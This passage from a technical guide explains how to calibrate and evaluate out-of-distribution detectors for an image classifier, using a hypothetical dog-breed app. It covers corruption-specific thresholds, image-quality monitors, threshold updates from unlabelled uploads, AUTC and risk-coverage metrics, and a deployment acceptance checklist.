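| Separate thresholds | 5% | 5% | 9% | 9% |

Calibrating on a mixed set cuts false alarms on blurred dogs to 9% but makes the detector miss a quarter of sharp cats. If the blur is heavier than expected and adds 2 to every score, the mixed threshold also flags 37% of dogs. Separate thresholds work better here, but the app has to identify each photo's condition correctly. If it mistakes sharp photos for blurred ones, it applies the higher threshold and misses 36% of the cats.

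*A Few Large Shifts* provides evidence that setting a separate threshold for each condition restores the false-alarm rate. A threshold set on clean images gave close to 5% false alarms under mild changes in brightness and contrast but flagged too many images with severe pixelation or noise. Resetting it for each condition brought the rate to between 4.50% and 5.36% in all five conditions tested. Operators can expect a similar result from any score if they have enough photos from each condition, because they choose each threshold to give the target false-alarm rate.

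Resetting the threshold can't restore lost separation. If blur raises only the dogs' scores by 1, a new threshold brings false alarms back to 5%, but the detector then misses 36% of cats instead of 9%. An operator should recalculate the miss rate whenever the threshold changes. If AUROC has also fallen under joint corruption, the operator needs a different score.

The direction of the correction can also depend on the type of corruption. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran detectors on networks with random weights, heavily blurred images tended to look OOD and heavily noisy ones tended to look in-distribution. Trained networks may behave differently, but a single threshold for both blur and noise could be too low for one and too high for the other.

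### An image-quality monitor beside the detector

A separate monitor could decide whether a photo is damaged, then choose the threshold for it or ask the user for another photo.

In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for networks that locate objects in a scene. They attached a small network to features from several layers of the main network. They trained it to give similar outputs for different images with the same damage, and different outputs for images with different damage. The monitor's score is the distance between a new image's output and the average output for clean images. The main network stays unchanged because its results should not depend on the damage that the monitor measures.

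The table compares the monitor with standard OOD scores on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. It gives each method's AUROC, in percent, for separating corrupted images from clean ones. The main network is the same throughout.

| Score | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality monitor | 88.6 | 89.8 | 97.1 |
| KNN | 65.9 | 72.1 | 78.9 |
| ViM | 63.3 | 70.0 | 75.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 62.9 | 70.3 | 74.6 |

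The monitor's biggest advantage is on slightly damaged images, but it would still miss many of them. If its scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flags 5% of clean images would detect only about half of the images at severity 1 and about 85% at severity 5. Suppose the breed app used a monitor this accurate to choose between the two thresholds for slightly blurred photos. About half of the blurred dogs would still get the sharp-photo threshold, so the false-alarm rate on blurred dogs would be about 15%, compared with 26% with a single threshold and 5% if the monitor identified every blurred photo.

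Real weather was harder for the monitor than synthetic damage. Its AUROC ranged from 64% to 91% across snow, fog and rain in three driving datasets. Adding synthetic weather to its training raised that range to 72–97%. Operators should therefore train the monitor on the kinds of damage they expect and test it on photos from real devices.

A quality monitor can't detect new objects or predict whether the classifier will label a damaged photo correctly. Becker and colleagues set the monitor's threshold on clean images and warn that a different camera may require recalibration. Replacing the main network may also require retraining the monitor. The monitor adds its own false alarms. If it and the OOD detector each flag 5% of sharp dog photos independently, almost 10% get at least one flag. An operator who can review only 5% has to divide that 5% between the monitor and the detector.

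### Recalibrating on incoming photos

An operator can also update the detector from unlabelled uploads as they arrive. This does not require knowing the damage in advance, but the detector's own mistakes may feed into the updates. DART carries this risk when it moves its reference points.

Balachandran studied detectors that keep a bank of the most OOD-looking inputs and compare new inputs with it. On a day with no cats, such a detector still adds its most unusual dogs to the bank. Similar dogs then look more suspicious, so the detector adds more of them. If $\rho$ is the share of dogs in the bank, Balachandran models the chance that the next addition is also a dog as $a + b\rho$. For $b$ below 1, the share settles at

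$$\rho^* = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

with an upper limit of 100%. The measured value of $b$ was about 0.95, which leaves little room for error. With that value, the bank ends up 20% dogs if $a$ is 0.01 and entirely dogs if $a$ is 0.05.

In streams where 1% of inputs were OOD and arrived in bursts, this feedback lowered the detector's AUROC in all 96 settings, by up to 41 points. To counter this, Balachandran compares candidates for the bank with a fixed set of known inputs instead of the bank itself. This kept wrongly added inputs to at most 11% of the bank, but the cleaner bank did not improve detection, so an operator has little reason to maintain one.

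Updating only the threshold is more promising. Even if every flagged photo is a dog, flagging a small enough share of all uploads limits the false-alarm rate among dogs. Balachandran's method, CDC, chooses the threshold so that the flagged share of recent uploads is

$$\alpha\,(1-\pi_{\text{max}}) - \varepsilon$$

where $\pi_{\text{max}}$ is an upper limit on the share of OOD uploads and $\varepsilon$ is a margin for sampling error. For a 5% target, a 2% limit and 10,000 uploads, the margin is about 1.4 points, so the detector flags about 3.5% of uploads. Balachandran tested a version that estimates $\pi_{\text{max}}$ from the stream, with a 10% target, in 1,695 cases where the old threshold had become unreliable. The false-alarm rate stayed below 10% in all of them and averaged 4.2%. In the median case, CDC caught 67% as many OOD inputs as a threshold set with correct labels.

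This method is weakest when OOD inputs suddenly become common. If cat owners start using the app and 20% of uploads show cats, a detector that flags 3.5% of uploads will catch fewer than one in five of the cat photos.

Balachandran also proves that no method can avoid this kind of tradeoff without labels or further assumptions. A rise in high scores could mean that dog photos have become blurrier or that new objects resembling unusual dogs have arrived, and the scores can look identical in both cases. In the worst case, a method that keeps false alarms at 5% when known inputs drift can catch at most

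$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

of the OOD inputs. For the breed app, this limit is 84% when 1% of uploads are OOD and 51% when 5% are. The preprint appeared in July 2026, so others have had little time to check its proofs, but the ambiguity between drift and new objects is easy to verify.

An operator could resolve the ambiguity by having people label 300 random uploads a week, whatever their scores. If the false-alarm rate had risen from 5% to 26%, the sample would show it clearly. The labeled dogs could also go into the next calibration set. Checking only flagged photos wouldn't work as well, because the operator wouldn't find missed cats or see how ordinary dogs score.

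For most image services, separate thresholds with a quality monitor and a weekly labelled sample are easier to check than a detector that updates itself. If the operator can't identify the damage when a photo arrives, calibrating on a realistic mix of sharp and damaged photos is simpler, provided the extra misses on sharp photos are acceptable.

### Metrics for the final comparison

An operator should compare detectors by their false-alarm and miss rates at the threshold they will use. Because the choice of threshold matters in use, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which averages both error rates over every possible threshold. A later study of arc welding, *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), discusses AUTC for the same reason.

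For scores between 0 and 1, AUTC reduces to a simple formula:

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\bar{S}_{\text{OOD}} - \bar{S}_{\text{ID}})}{2}$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the average score of each group. Lower values are better. The formula shows that AUTC rewards widely separated scores, but also that it doesn't change when blur adds the same amount to every score, as long as the scores stay between 0 and 1. It therefore misses the same problem as AUROC. The two areas that make up AUTC do reveal the shift when reported separately, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend, because one rises and the other falls.

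Risk–coverage curves also include the classifier's own errors. Coverage is the share of uploads that the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted uploads with a wrong label, including every accepted cat. To draw the curve, the evaluator accepts the least suspicious photos first and recalculates the risk as coverage grows.

Suppose the breed classifier labels 90% of dogs correctly. Without a detector, 10.9% of all uploads get a wrong label, counting the cats. On a clear day, the invented detector lowers the error rate among accepted photos to 10.1% at 94% coverage, if its scores are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes. Another detector might also flag 586 photos but catch only 50 non-dogs and 300 mislabelled dogs, which would lower the error rate to 7.9%. When OOD inputs are rare, a detector that catches the classifier's mistakes can help users more than one that is better at detecting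 new classes.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) evaluates the same OOD scores on both tasks. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that, with corrupted known classes and clean new ones, MSP's AUROC averaged 55.5% over 13 networks for finding new classes, which is close to chance, but 80.8% for separating correctly labelled images from all others. Mahalanobis distance scored 43.6% and 57.1%, respectively. On these results, an operator who needs to find new animals should reject MSP, but one who needs to find wrong labels might keep it.

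### An acceptance checklist

The operator should write down the limits for false alarms, misses and response time before running the final test. This test should use new photos, because repeated comparisons on the same photos favour detectors that happened to do well on them.

| Check | What to measure | When to reject or restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Worst corruption type | False alarms and misses for each type expected in use | Reject if any common type exceeds a limit, even if the average is acceptable. |
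| Slight damage | The same rates on photos that people can still label | Reject if flags exceed review capacity on a day when most uploads are damaged. |
| Heavy damage | The same rates on photos that people struggle to label | If the detector fails only here, use it with a quality monitor that turns such photos away. |
| Near-OOD inputs | Misses on each kind of similar object, such as wolves and foxes | Reject if misses exceed the limit on a kind that users are likely to upload. |
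| Frozen threshold | All error rates at the threshold planned for deployment | Ignore results from thresholds reset on test photos. |
| Repeated training | Results from at least three networks, each with its own threshold | Reject if the planned network exceeds a limit, and investigate if any other does. |
| Latency | Response time on the real device, including the slowest 1% of requests | Reject if these requests take too long. |
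| Ensemble | Errors and running cost compared with the best single network | Reject the ensemble if it saves less than it costs. |

The near-OOD check needs varied photos because detectors can have specific blind spots, such as ink in colours unlike the lesion's. A detector that passes a test with brown foxes might fail on white ones. In tests by Anthony and colleagues, colour affected scores based on hidden features more than scores based mainly on the classifier's outputs.

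The operator should decide whether to use any improvement from the ensemble to catch more non-dogs or to flag fewer dogs. At the same false-alarm rate, the invented ensemble of five networks caught more non-dogs than the single network. If the operator instead raises the ensemble's threshold until its catch rate matches the single network's, the number of dogs flagged on a clear day falls from 495 to about 58. On the blurred day, the same threshold flags about 1,090 dogs, compared with 2,569 for the single network. Whether the reduction in reviews justifies five times the computation depends mostly on what a review costs.

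A detector that passes the checks should first run for a few weeks without affecting users, while people review a random sample of uploads. The approval covers only the tested network, threshold and image processing. If the operator retrains the classifier, adds a breed, supports a new camera or changes the app's compression, they need to set the threshold again and repeat the affected checks.
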